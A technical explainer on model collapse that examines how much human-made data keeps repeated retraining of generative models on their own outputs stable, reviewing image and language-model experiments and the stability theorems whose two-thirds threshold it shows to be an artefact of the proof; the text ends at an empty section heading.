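# How much human data keeps repeated retraining on model outputs stable

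## The retraining loop and how the share of human data is measured

A generative model is a program that learns the statistical pattern of data such as text or photographs and produces new examples that follow it. Developers of large language models take part of their training text from the web, where people also post text written by such models, so new models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *Model collapse* usually means the gradual loss of quality or variety that can follow when this cycle repeats, although researchers define the term in several ways. Including human-made data in the training set slows or stops this loss. Published figures for how much human data a developer needs range from two-thirds of every training set to any fixed fraction above zero. Much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers measure the share of human data and define a stable loop.

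### The loop

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, describe the loop as a short algorithm. An experimenter fits a first model to n real examples (data that people made, or that come from the true source). That model generates λ·n synthetic examples, where λ is a number the experimenter picks. The experimenter then trains the next model on the real and synthetic examples together. The new model generates a synthetic set that replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Each pass through the cycle is a round.

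Versions of the loop also differ in where each round's training starts. Bertrand and colleagues fine-tune the same model repeatedly, starting each round from the previous round's parameters. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, start every round from a newly initialised network. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a loop for the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. Each round fine-tunes the same base model on all the data collected so far. The measured share of human data excludes any human text used to train the base model, so it can be low even if the base model was trained on a great deal of human text.

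### What happens with no human data

A finite sample of a model's output leaves out some rare events. Yarin Gal of Oxford University, one of the researchers who made model collapse widely known, told Communications of the ACM that a rare event missing from one round's generated data is absent from the next model's training set, so it never comes back. Each round loses a few more rare cases, and the data concentrates on the common ones.

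A bell curve refitted to its own samples shows the same thing in a form simple enough to calculate. The model has two parameters, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. In each round the model generates n numbers, and the mean and variance of those numbers become the parameters of the next model. Every generated number equals μ + σz, where z is a standard normal draw, so the new variance is the old variance times a random factor:

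σ²(t+1) = σ²(t) · S/(n − 1), where S follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The factor S/(n − 1) averages exactly 1, because the formula for the variance is unbiased. The expected variance therefore never changes. The expected standard deviation does change, because it involves a square root, and the average of the square root of a varying quantity is always smaller than the square root of its average (Jensen's inequality). Bertrand and colleagues obtain from this

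E[σ(t)] = α(n)^t · σ(0), with α(n) = E[√S]/√(n − 1) < 1.

The expected spread shrinks by the same factor, α(n), in every round. With 10 samples per round, α(n) is about 0.973 and the expected spread halves in about 25 rounds. Halving takes about 275 rounds with 100 samples and about 2,770 with 1,000. Larger samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it. α(n) reaches 1 and the effect vanishes only in the population limit, the idealised case of unlimited samples, so theorems that assume this limit leave the effect out.

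The expected variance stays constant even though the expected spread goes to zero, because a shrinking minority of runs acquire a very large variance and hold the average up while nearly all the others narrow towards a single point. Earlier results concerned averages over runs, but Ott's Munich master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves convergence for almost every individual run. It finds collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for studying individual runs because a developer of a large language model goes through only one chain of models, so an average over many hypothetical chains gives that developer little guidance.

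Separately from the loss of spread, the mean takes a random step each round. Nothing pulls it back, so its expected squared distance from the true mean grows by σ(0)²/n every time. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical survey of the field, points out that this wandering drives the expected total error of the refitted bell curve to infinity. The loss of spread adds only a bounded amount, so the vanishing of rare cases does not cause the divergence, though it could easily be mistaken for the cause.

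Real data pulls the model's mean back toward the true mean. If a fraction h of each round's data comes from the true source, then in the population limit the new mean is h times the true mean plus (1 − h) times the old one, so the old error is multiplied by 1 − h. With finite samples, each round also adds some new error, and experimenters want to know how large h must be for this correction to outweigh it.

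### Four ways to count human data

Suppose a developer has 100 human-written documents and, in each round, adds 50 written by the latest model. The synthetic-to-real ratio λ is 50/100, or 1/2, and the real share h is 100/150, or 2/3. The conversion is h = 1/(1 + λ), and Bertrand and colleagues use these proportions when they describe training as sampling from a mixture of the two sources. A ratio of 1 means half the data is real. A ratio of 1/2 is easy to misread that way, especially because Bertrand and colleagues sometimes call λ the fraction of generated data.

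Papers also define λ differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) uses λ for the synthetic share, and *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) also uses λ = 1 for a fully synthetic training set. In these two papers λ = 1 therefore means h = 0, while elsewhere it means h = 1/2.

The weight w sets how much the real examples count in the training loss, the measure of the model's error that training minimises. This loss is w times the average loss on the real examples plus (1 − w) times the average loss on the synthetic ones. If every document counts equally, w equals the share of human data h, here 2/3. A developer can instead set w to 1/2 while leaving the documents, and so h, unchanged. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) divides a group's weight by its share of the data, so each human document then counts 0.75 and each synthetic one counts twice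 as much, 1.5.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) considers equal amounts of real and synthetic data in each round, so h = 1/2, and finds that the best weight on the real part is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. This figure, one of the best known in the field, is a value of w, so it does not mean that 62 per cent of the data should be human. Weighting also requires the developer to know which documents are human and which are synthetic, and *Communications of the ACM* reports that no method yet separates the two reliably in text from the web.

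The last quantity is the human share of the whole accumulated pool. Suppose the developer keeps every document and adds 100 new human documents and 50 synthetic ones each round. Each new batch is then 2/3 human. After ten rounds the pool holds 1,600 documents, of which 1,100 (69 per cent) are human. The original 100 human documents make up 6.25 per cent of the pool, and after a hundred rounds they make up less than 1 per cent. If the developer collects no new human documents, the pool after ten rounds holds 600 documents, of which 100 are human, so h has fallen to 1/6.

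As the pool grows, each new batch affects the model only in proportion to its share of the pool, even if two-thirds of the batch is human data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, therefore measure the fresh real information in each round by multiplying the real share of the new batch by the batch's weight in the pool. In the example, the tenth round brings in 2/3 × 150/1,600, or 6.25 per cent, and the hundredth only about 0.7 per cent. A constant share of human data in each batch thus corrects the total less and less each round, and their theorem settles whether these corrections still add up to enough to keep retraining stable.

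### Where the human data comes from, and what becomes of the old data

Fixed real data is the original human dataset reused in every round, while fresh real data is newly collected in each round. The distinction goes back to *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024), a Rice University study that compared three loops: synthetic data alone, synthetic data with a fixed real set, and synthetic data with a new real set each time (Rice University, *Breaking MAD*). The study concluded that quality or diversity declines without enough fresh real data in each generation. Bertrand and colleagues responded that a fixed set can be enough if the first model is good and the real share is high.

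Papers do not always use the word "fresh" in this sense. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports an experiment on radiology reports in which each round "freshly drew" its real examples from one base dataset. This is fixed real data, because no round used reports from outside that dataset. The experiment held the training set at 5,000 reports and set the real share at 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent, so synthetic reports replaced real ones as h fell. The loop of Bertrand and colleagues keeps all n real examples and adds synthetic ones. Two experiments with h = 1/2 can therefore differ considerably in how much real data the model loses. The radiology model saw 2,500 real reports instead of the 5,000 in an all-real set, while the image models of Bertrand and colleagues kept their entire original training set.

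The other distinction is what happens to earlier data. Under *replace*, each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, including the human data, while under *accumulate* it is added to the earlier data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls these regimes "discard" and "augment". Gerstgrasser and colleagues regard accumulation as more realistic, citing the growth of the training sets for Meta's Llama models from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over three generations. Real practice probably falls between the two, since developers also filter what they keep.

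A growing pool differs from replacement in that it retains the human data and is larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues separate these two effects with an intermediate case, in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool would have been. In their linear model, the error then still grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas under plain replacement it grows linearly. The larger size therefore slows the growth of the error, and retaining the human data keeps the error bounded. *Collapse or Thrive* adds a variant in which the pool accumulates but each model trains only on a subset of fixed size, as a developer with a limited computing budget might do.

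The table shows the result of these regimes after ten rounds, for the example of 100 original documents and 50 synthetic ones per round.

| Regime | Documents in the training set | Real share h | Share of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the original set, replace only the synthetic data | 150 | 67% | 67% |
| Accumulate, no fresh real data | 600 | 17% | 17% |
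| Accumulate, 100 fresh real documents per round | 1,600 | 69% | 6% |

Bertrand and colleagues study the loop in the second row, which is neither pure replacement nor accumulation. All four rows are special cases of a formula in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024). The formula treats each round's training distribution as a weighted mixture of the original real distribution and the outputs of all earlier models.

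### What "stable" means

In the weakest sense in common use, a loop is stable if its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define avoiding collapse this way, so the error may rise over the rounds as long as it does not rise without limit. A loop can meet this standard and still produce a model much worse than the one it started from. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) therefore reserves "prevent" for loops that do better than that, and uses "mitigate" when performance levels off below the first model's. A bounded average error can also hide the loss of rare cases, which matters a lot in political or moral text, where minority views are by definition rare. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Communications of the ACM that less represented groups could disappear from the data this way, and that researchers had not studied the problem well.

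Bertrand and colleagues prove a stronger result, that retraining can lead back to the best model in the class. The class is the set of all models that a given architecture can express, and the best one is the model that would fit unlimited real data most closely. Their main theorem assumes the population limit and a start close to that best model, and shows that repeated retraining then returns to it if λ is small enough. The theorem's sufficient condition requires a real share above two-thirds. A companion theorem for finite samples shows only that the model stays near the best one. Neither theorem guarantees that the model is close to the true distribution, because even the best model in the class may fit the data poorly.

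Recovering the true distribution is a stricter standard. Turgeman and Tirer require the expected distance between the model and the true distribution to go to zero as the rounds continue. This can happen only when the model class contains the true distribution and new information about it keeps arriving. A loop that reuses one fixed human dataset cannot meet this standard for any h, because its only information about the true distribution comes from the original n examples.

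Finally, a developer may want models to keep improving as data grows. Models trained on real data improve with more of it along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and one of them is a departure from these curves. Yunzhen Feng of New York University told Communications of the ACM that a careless mixture can reach similar performance but needs far more data and computation. A loop may keep its error bounded in every round and still fail to improve with more data as the scaling laws predict.

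A threshold for h is meaningful only if it specifies one of these senses, and researchers have disagreed about the same curve because they didn't say which sense they meant. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

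## The first sweeps: image generators and a small language model

The face-generator curve that the two groups interpreted differently comes from an experiment that Alemohammad et al. first posted in July 2023. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable loop on a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. Neither team was looking for a minimum share of human data, and each tested only a few mixtures, but later work on that question starts from their results.

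### Three loops for image generators

Alemohammad et al. trained a new model from scratch in every round. They used two main kinds of generator. StyleGAN2, which learns by competing against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones, was trained on 70,000 face photographs (the FFHQ collection, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels). A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits (the MNIST collection).

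They scored each round in three ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after a recognition network has encoded them, and lower is better. Precision, the fraction of generated pictures that lie close to some real picture, measures quality. Recall, the fraction of real pictures that lie close to some generated one, measures variety. They called a loop MAD (Model Autophagy Disorder, a reference to mad cow disease) if the expected distance between the model and the true distribution grows from round to round.

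They also varied how the models generate. Users of image generators often give up variety for quality by generating only typical images, and most generators have a setting for this. Alemohammad et al. call the setting λ, but this report uses s to avoid confusion with the synthetic-to-real ratio. At s = 1 the model samples faithfully, and smaller values keep its output closer to the most typical images.

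With no real data after the first round (h = 0) and s = 1, FID rose while precision and recall fell, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible. With s below 1, the pictures kept their quality but lost variety faster. Neither curve levelled off. Alemohammad et al. also ran a simpler digit generator for 100 rounds, and it got worse on all three measures throughout.

In the loop with fixed real data, the face generator trained in every round on all 70,000 photographs, plus 70,000 synthetic faces from each earlier model. The real share, h, fell from 1/2 in round two to 1/3 in round three and 1/6 in round six. Quality and variety still declined, though more slowly than with no real photographs, until they levelled off, a result Gerstgrasser and colleagues later emphasised. The digit generator trained on 60,000 real digits and 60,000 from the latest model, so h stayed at 1/2, but its FID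 also rose. Alemohammad et al. concluded that a fixed real set delays the decline but cannot prevent it.

In an appendix, Alemohammad et al. reran the digit experiment with a pool of synthetic digits from all earlier models, which lowers the real share h to 1/10 by round ten. This version degraded more slowly than the one that held h at 1/2 and used only the latest model's digits, probably because the pool still contained output from the early models, which were close to the real data. The speed of decline therefore doesn't depend on h alone, which complicates any attempt to set a threshold for it.

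In the loop with fresh real data, by contrast, FID settled within a few rounds, at the same level whether the first model had learned from 2,000 digits or 3,000. Each round trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones (h = 1/2). Alemohammad et al. based their main conclusion, that enough fresh data prevents the disorder, on this result, but they gave no figure for how much is enough. Their comparison of fresh with fixed digits is also uneven, because the fresh loop trained on 4,000 images a round and the fixed loop on 120,000. They could not have used 60,000 fresh digits every round, because the whole training collection has only that many.

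### The share of fresh data in the simulations

Only the simulations with bell curves, in 100 dimensions, tried a wide range of shares: 100, 10, 3, 1 and 0.3 per cent real. With faithful sampling the error fell at every share as the total dataset grew, though it fell more slowly with less real data. A short calculation for the mean shows why even a tiny share is enough for this. Suppose each round uses n examples, of which a fraction h are fresh, and the spread stays at its true value σ. The old error shrinks by the factor 1 − h, and finite sampling adds new error with variance σ²/n. The two effects balance when the variance V of the model's mean satisfies

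V = (1 − h)²V + σ²/n, which gives V = σ²/(n·h·(2 − h)).

Each round uses n·h fresh real examples, and the loop ends up as accurate as a model trained once on (2 − h) times that many real examples. With 100 fresh and 900 synthetic examples per round, that is 190 real examples. The synthetic data help a little because they carry information from earlier fresh batches. The loop's squared error is still about five times that of a loop that trains on 1,000 real examples every round, so a loop that began with 1,000 real examples would get worse for a while and then level off.

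Sampling that favours typical output changes this. In the simulations s multiplies the variance of the generated data, so in the population limit the model's variance v, as a fraction of the true variance, settles where v = h + (1 − h)·s·v, or

v = h/(1 − (1 − h)s).

At s = 0.9, a loop with 10 per cent real data keeps 53 per cent of the true variance, and one with half real data keeps 91 per cent. A larger dataset with the same share of real data can't restore the lost variance, because the formula does not depend on the dataset size n. Alemohammad et al. found in simulation that, with 10 per cent real data and s even slightly below 1, the error stopped improving however large they made the dataset.

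They then asked how much synthetic data a developer can add before the result is worse than using the fresh real data alone. For s below 1, this amount levelled off as the number of real examples grew, so the share of real data needed to meet this standard climbs towards 1 for large datasets. Any real share above zero was enough to keep the error bounded in these simulations. With fixed real data, synthetic examples lowered accuracy at every ratio they tried once the real examples outnumbered the dimensions.

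### A language model retrained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process with two stages. The model first loses the tails of the distribution, then converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Their general description of the loop includes some data from the original source in each round (the real share h), but their theorems set h to zero, so their evidence on mixtures is only experimental.

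The experiment used OPT-125m, Meta's language model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It measured the model's perplexity on human-written test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real WikiText-2 articles.

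To make the next round's data, Shumailov and colleagues split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They generated with a five-way beam search, a method that keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours typical text. The result was a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They ran nine rounds, five times over with different random seeds, under two conditions:

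- In one, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and no original text remained after the first model.
- In the other, each model trained for ten epochs, and every round included a random 10 per cent of the original text.

The paper gives perplexity for each round only in a graph. Without original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in the later models, to between the mid-fifties and about 60. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss with 10 per cent original text as minor, and they plot it on a scale that runs only from 32 to 42. Without original text, the output also deteriorated visibly. By the ninth round, a prompt about the builders of English church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers penalised repetition to check whether repeated phrases were the cause, but the models did even worse, and perplexity doubled.

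The 10 per cent result is hard to interpret because the two conditions differ in the number of epochs as well as in the data. No run used ten epochs without original text, so the two effects cannot be separated. The original text was a fixed set of real data, and each round sampled a new random tenth of it, so the nine rounds together used about 61 per cent of its blocks. The value of h was 1/11 if that tenth was added to a full-sized synthetic set, and 1/10 if it replaced part of one.

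Human data also entered the other condition, which nominally had none. The prompts came from the original articles, and Shumailov and colleagues chose the model that did best on real validation text as the base for later rounds. They note that collapse could therefore be worse in practice. They advised preserving access to the original data and continuing to collect text that models did not write, but they did not propose a proportion of human data.

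### Reruns and objections

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) reran the language-model loop with some of these leaks closed. Each round started from the original OPT-125m weights and trained for two epochs on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. The model generated its synthetic blocks from an empty start, with no human prompt, and sampled faithfully instead of using beam search. Le ran ten rounds with five seeds and four shares of real data, measured perplexity, and counted rare words. The first model, trained on human text, had a perplexity of 47.

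| Real share h | Perplexity after ten rounds | Rare words remaining in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

This confirms the direction of the 2024 result, and perplexity levelled off in all three mixtures. But ten per cent real data looks much less protective than it did in *Nature*: perplexity settled 45 per cent above its starting value, and the model's training text had lost almost a third of its rare words. Even at h = 1/2, perplexity settled 11 per cent higher. Le's loop is stable in the sense that error stays bounded, but no mixture returned to the quality of the first model.

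Le also found that the loop without human text kept 59 per cent of rare words, compared with the 33 per cent expected from simply resampling the previous round's word counts. The most obvious source of the difference is the pretrained weights, because every round started from them and they hold knowledge that never passes through the loop. Results from loops that fine-tune a pretrained model therefore probably understate how much a model trained from scratch on the same mixture would degrade.

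Other evidence also supports the direction of the image result. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a base diffusion model trained on 1.28 million real ImageNet pictures worsened from an FID of 2.56 to 6.07 after fine-tuning on 1.5 million of its own pictures. The claim that fixed real data only delays the decline has held up less well. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad's later paper, partly accepts the reply by Bertrand and colleagues, citing their work as showing that a loop with fixed real data can level off. It still credits fresh real data, or other outside information such as a verifier, with preventing the decline altogether.

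Most objections to the *Nature* experiment concern its realism, not its measurements. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) call it impractical to train each model only on its predecessor's output. They traced the published training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that developers reuse old datasets and add new web text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly summarizes the later literature as finding that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and that realistic training may make collapse less severe. This criticism is fair for the condition with no original text, but it applies less to the mixtures, which are closer to actual practice.

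### The limits of a sweep

The result of an experiment that varies the share of human data depends on the training recipe. Beam search, the number of epochs, the size of each round's dataset and the starting weights all affect the score curve, and the gap between Le's 10 per cent result and the earlier one shows by how much. Several later studies of language models kept much of the original design. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) ran ten rounds with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two other small models, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) used OPT-125m and GPT-2 with the same five-way beam search. Both used WikiText-2, which contains only English Wikipedia articles that editors rated Good or Featured, so agreement among these studies is little evidence about opinionated text or other languages. Some later fine-tuning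 sweeps, which let the data accumulate, used other material.

A more serious problem is that the scores change little when a model loses rare content. Perplexity averages over all tokens. If a model came to rate 1 per cent of the tokens in a test text as a hundred times less likely than before, and predicted everything else equally well, its perplexity would rise by under 5 per cent, from 34 to about 35.6. Similarly, losing a group that makes up 1 per cent of the real pictures can lower recall by at most 0.01. Alemohammad et al. still had a good reason to choose recall over plain variance, because in a test with 25 separate clusters of points, variance showed less clearly that the clusters were disappearing one by one. Ott describes the early phase of collapse as one in which rare patterns thin out while average performance appears stable, and Xie and Hu also place the decline on rare entities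 early.

Le's experiments with a simple word-counting model, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, show that perplexity and the survival of rare words can diverge. After twelve rounds, perplexity was 1.3 times its starting value both in a loop with half fresh text and in a loop that kept all past data, but the first had lost 14 per cent of its rare words and the second had lost none. When Le filtered the synthetic text to favour rare words, 56 per cent of them survived, compared with 20 per cent in an unfiltered synthetic loop, but perplexity was much worse.

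The same share of human data also protects common content better than rare content. An item that makes up a fraction π of human text is missing from a batch of m fresh tokens with probability (1 − π)^m. Le's corpora for the word-counting model held 30,000 tokens a round. At h = 10 per cent, a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the fresh text, and at h = 50 per cent about 14 per cent. A word that occurs once in 1,000 tokens almost certainly appears in both cases. A share large enough to preserve common words can therefore leave rare ones dependent on the model's copying. Enlarging the dataset at the same h helps rare words as much as raising h does.

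The small number of rounds also limits what these sweeps can show. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that, for simple word-frequency models with no human data after the first round, the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word with a hundred occurrences lasts about ten times as long as a word with ten. Nine or ten rounds can therefore reveal only the first losses, and moderately rare words may look safe simply because the experiment ended. Showing that a curve stays flat beyond ten rounds takes a proof, such as the stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues.

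## The stability theorem that asked for two-thirds real data

The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues covers any number of retraining rounds that each include the same original human data. Even in the most favourable case, it guarantees a return to the best model in the class only if the real share h is above two-thirds. That threshold comes from a step in the proof, not from the retraining process itself. A tighter version of the same argument lowers it to about a sixth in the example worked below, and the proof's central formula implies that any positive share is enough, at least for small errors and unlimited samples.

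### The loop as a function of the parameters

The theorem concerns models trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible. Write θ for the current model's parameters and log p_θ(x) for the logarithm of the probability it assigns to an example x. The next model's parameters θ′ maximise

E_real[log p_θ′(x)] + λ·E_θ[log p_θ′(x)],

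where E_real averages over the real data, E_θ averages over the current model's output, and λ is the synthetic-to-real ratio. Theorem 1 assumes the population limit, so both averages are exact. Because each round fine-tunes the previous model, training moves to the nearest maximum.

Let θ* be the best model in the class, the one that maximises the first term alone. Retraining from θ* gives θ* again for any value of λ, because θ* maximises both terms. It maximises the first by definition, and the second because no model predicts the output of θ* better than θ* itself. Real training always ends slightly away from θ*, so stability depends on whether a round of retraining shrinks or enlarges a small error.

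The answer in the paper depends on three quantities:

- ε is the distance between the best model's distribution and the true one. Bertrand and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero if the class contains the true distribution.
- L measures smoothness. It limits how much the second derivatives of log p_θ(x), taken with respect to the parameters, can change from one example x to another.
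- κ (the paper's α) measures curvature. It is a lower limit on how sharply the average log-likelihood of real data bends downwards as the parameters move away from θ*, in whichever direction it bends least.

ε, L and κ enter the result only through the combination q = εL/κ. A small q means that the best model's misfit to the data is small relative to how sharply the data determine its parameters.

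### What one round does to a small error

Call G(θ) the parameters that one round produces from θ. Since G(θ) is a maximum, the gradient of the objective is zero there. Moving the starting point θ a little changes that gradient in two ways. It moves the end point G(θ), and it changes the synthetic data, because a slightly different model generated them. The two changes must cancel for the gradient to stay at zero, so

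(A + λB)·J + λC = 0.

J is the Jacobian of the round, the matrix that turns a small error in θ into the error one round later. A is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of log p_θ(x) at θ*, averaged over real data, and B is the same Hessian averaged over the output of θ*. C is the effect of the change in the synthetic data.

C equals −B. For any model, the gradient of log p_θ(x) averages to zero over the model's own output, because probabilities always add up to one. Differentiating that identity gives B + C = 0, and so

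J = (A + λB)⁻¹·λB.

(The paper's lemma defines B as the matrix called C here, which has the opposite sign, but the later steps of its proof treat B as the Hessian.)

If the class contains the true distribution, the output of θ* has the same distribution as the real data, so A = B. The matrices then cancel, and J multiplies every error by λ/(1 + λ). This is the synthetic share 1 − h, the same factor as when refitting a bell curve's mean to a mixture. With half real data, each round halves the error, and with 1 per cent real data, each round removes 1 per cent of it. Any positive h therefore shrinks the error, so there is no threshold in this case.

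### Where the two-thirds came from

When the best model does not fit perfectly, A and B differ, and the proof has to bound the difference. Both are averages of the same matrix over two distributions that are ε apart, and the matrix changes by at most L per unit of distance. The norm of B − A is therefore at most Lε, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Dividing this bound by the curvature shows that the matrix M = A⁻¹B differs from the identity by at most q, so the norm of M is at most 1 + q.

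Bertrand and colleagues then write the Jacobian as (I + λM)⁻¹λM and expand it as a series:

J = λM − (λM)² + (λM)³ − …

To limit the norm of J, they replace each term by its largest possible size and add everything up. With x = λ(1 + q), the sum x + x² + x³ + … equals x/(1 − x), which is below 1 only if x is below 1/2. Their condition is therefore

λ(1 + q) < 1/2.

Since q cannot be negative, λ must be below 1/2, so h = 1/(1 + λ) must exceed 2/3. With an imperfect model class, the requirement is higher.

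The series alternates in sign, but the bound adds up the sizes of the terms and ignores their signs. If M were an ordinary number, the exact sum would be x/(1 + x), which is below 1 for every positive x. When the class contains the true distribution and λ = 1/2, the point where the published guarantee stops applying, the bound allows the error to stay the same after a round. The exact factor is 1/3, so each round removes two-thirds of the error.

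The paper also states the condition in two ways. The theorem and its proof have 1/2 on the right-hand side, but the conclusion has 1, which would make the lowest possible requirement h = 1/2. The 1 probably came from an intermediate step, because the series converges only if λ(1 + q) < 1. Anyone quoting the result should use the version with 1/2.

### The same loop with a sixth

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) mostly study loops in which people select the outputs, but they first return to the loop without selection. They point out that the earlier proof could not handle a synthetic share above one-third, and they change the step that caused this limit.

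Their idea is to take out the part of the matrix that is known exactly before limiting anything. They write I + λM as (1 + λ)I + λ(M − I). Only the second piece is uncertain, and its norm is at most λq. The inverse of the whole then has a norm of at most 1/(1 + λ − λq), and the Jacobian satisfies

‖J‖ ≤ λ(1 + q)/(1 + λ − λq).

This is below 1 whenever q < 1 and λ < 1/(2q). As q falls to zero, the limit on λ disappears and the bound becomes λ/(1 + λ). Ferbach and colleagues also restate the result in terms of the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best model and the current one, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, shrinks at the square of this rate.

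For q = 0.1, the original condition requires λ < 1/2.2, or about 0.45, which means a real share of about 69 per cent. The revised condition requires only λ < 5, which lowers the real share to about 17 per cent. The model, the data and the loop are the same in both calculations, so the 69 per cent figure came from the method of proof.

| q | Real share required by Bertrand and colleagues | Real share required by Ferbach and colleagues |
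|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 67% | any above 0 |
| 0.1 | above 69% | above 17% |
| 0.5 | above 75% | above 50% |
| 0.9 | above 79% | above 64% |

The two figures move closer together as the fit gets worse. For a model class that fits badly, the revised theorem still requires most of the data to be human.

### The debt to performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had already treated retraining as a function in supervised learning, finding a point it leaves unchanged and asking whether it shrinks errors around that point. Their paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), studies predictions that change the outcome they predict. For instance, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on the resulting defaults, its new data partly reflect its old model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is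 the best predictor for the data that its own use produces, and they give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a model.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the theorem in a form where the distance to the stable model shrinks in each round by the factor sβ/γ. Here s is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is the smoothness of the loss and γ is its curvature. Retraining converges if this factor is below 1. The ratio resembles q, and s is also written as ε in the literature, but it differs from the ε of Bertrand and colleagues, which measures how badly the best model fits.

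*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) has a closer counterpart to the real share, because it lets some of the data be independent of the model. If a fraction a of the data is independent, the factor becomes (1 − a)·sβ/γ. A generative model trained only on its own output, with unlimited samples, reproduces itself, which corresponds to a feedback factor of exactly 1. Multiplying by 1 − a gives the 1 − h of the perfectly specified loop.

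Bertrand and colleagues assume less than this literature does, and they prove less. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards everywhere and conclude that retraining converges from any starting point. According to Bertrand and colleagues, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes a stronger form of continuity in how the data depend on the model. Bertrand and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes assumptions only about the neighbourhood of θ*, and its conclusion holds only there.

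Work on performative prediction also offers a sharper test of the two-thirds figure. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, treats retraining as a linear map plus a constant. Retraining converges if the norm of the linear part is below 1, but this condition isn't necessary. When the model has finitely many parameters, retraining converges from every start exactly when the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is below 1. A matrix with a norm above 1 can lengthen some errors for a round or two and still shrink every error in the long run. Near θ*, the generative loop behaves almost like a linear map, so the same test applies to J.

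Both proofs limit the norm of J, but its eigenvalues are easy to find. The curvature assumption makes −A positive definite, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. The matrix −B is the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients, and so has no negative eigenvalues. It follows that M = (−A)⁻¹(−B) has only real eigenvalues μ ≥ 0, and that the eigenvalues of J are

λμ/(1 + λμ).

Each of these is below 1 for every finite λ and every q. In the population limit, the loop therefore returns to θ* from any sufficiently close start, as long as the share of real data is above zero. Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary. By this calculation, neither their condition nor that of Ferbach and colleagues is necessary.

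Whether the error falls in every round, and not just eventually, depends on how one measures it. The Euclidean distance between two sets of parameters changes if one rescales the parameters, although the model's behaviour does not. If one measures the error by the extra loss on real data, it falls in every round, again for any finite λ. This is because rescaling the parameters to make the curvature equal in all directions turns J into a symmetric matrix, whose norm equals its spectral radius.

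The share of real data does control how quickly the loop recovers from an error. The largest eigenvalue of J is at most λ(1 + q)/(1 + λ(1 + q)). With q = 0.1, the loop needs at most about 2 rounds to cut an error tenfold at h = 2/3, about 14 at h = 1/6, and about 250 at h = 1 per cent. A loop with very little human data still recovers from a disturbance, but many others may occur before it does.

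### The premises

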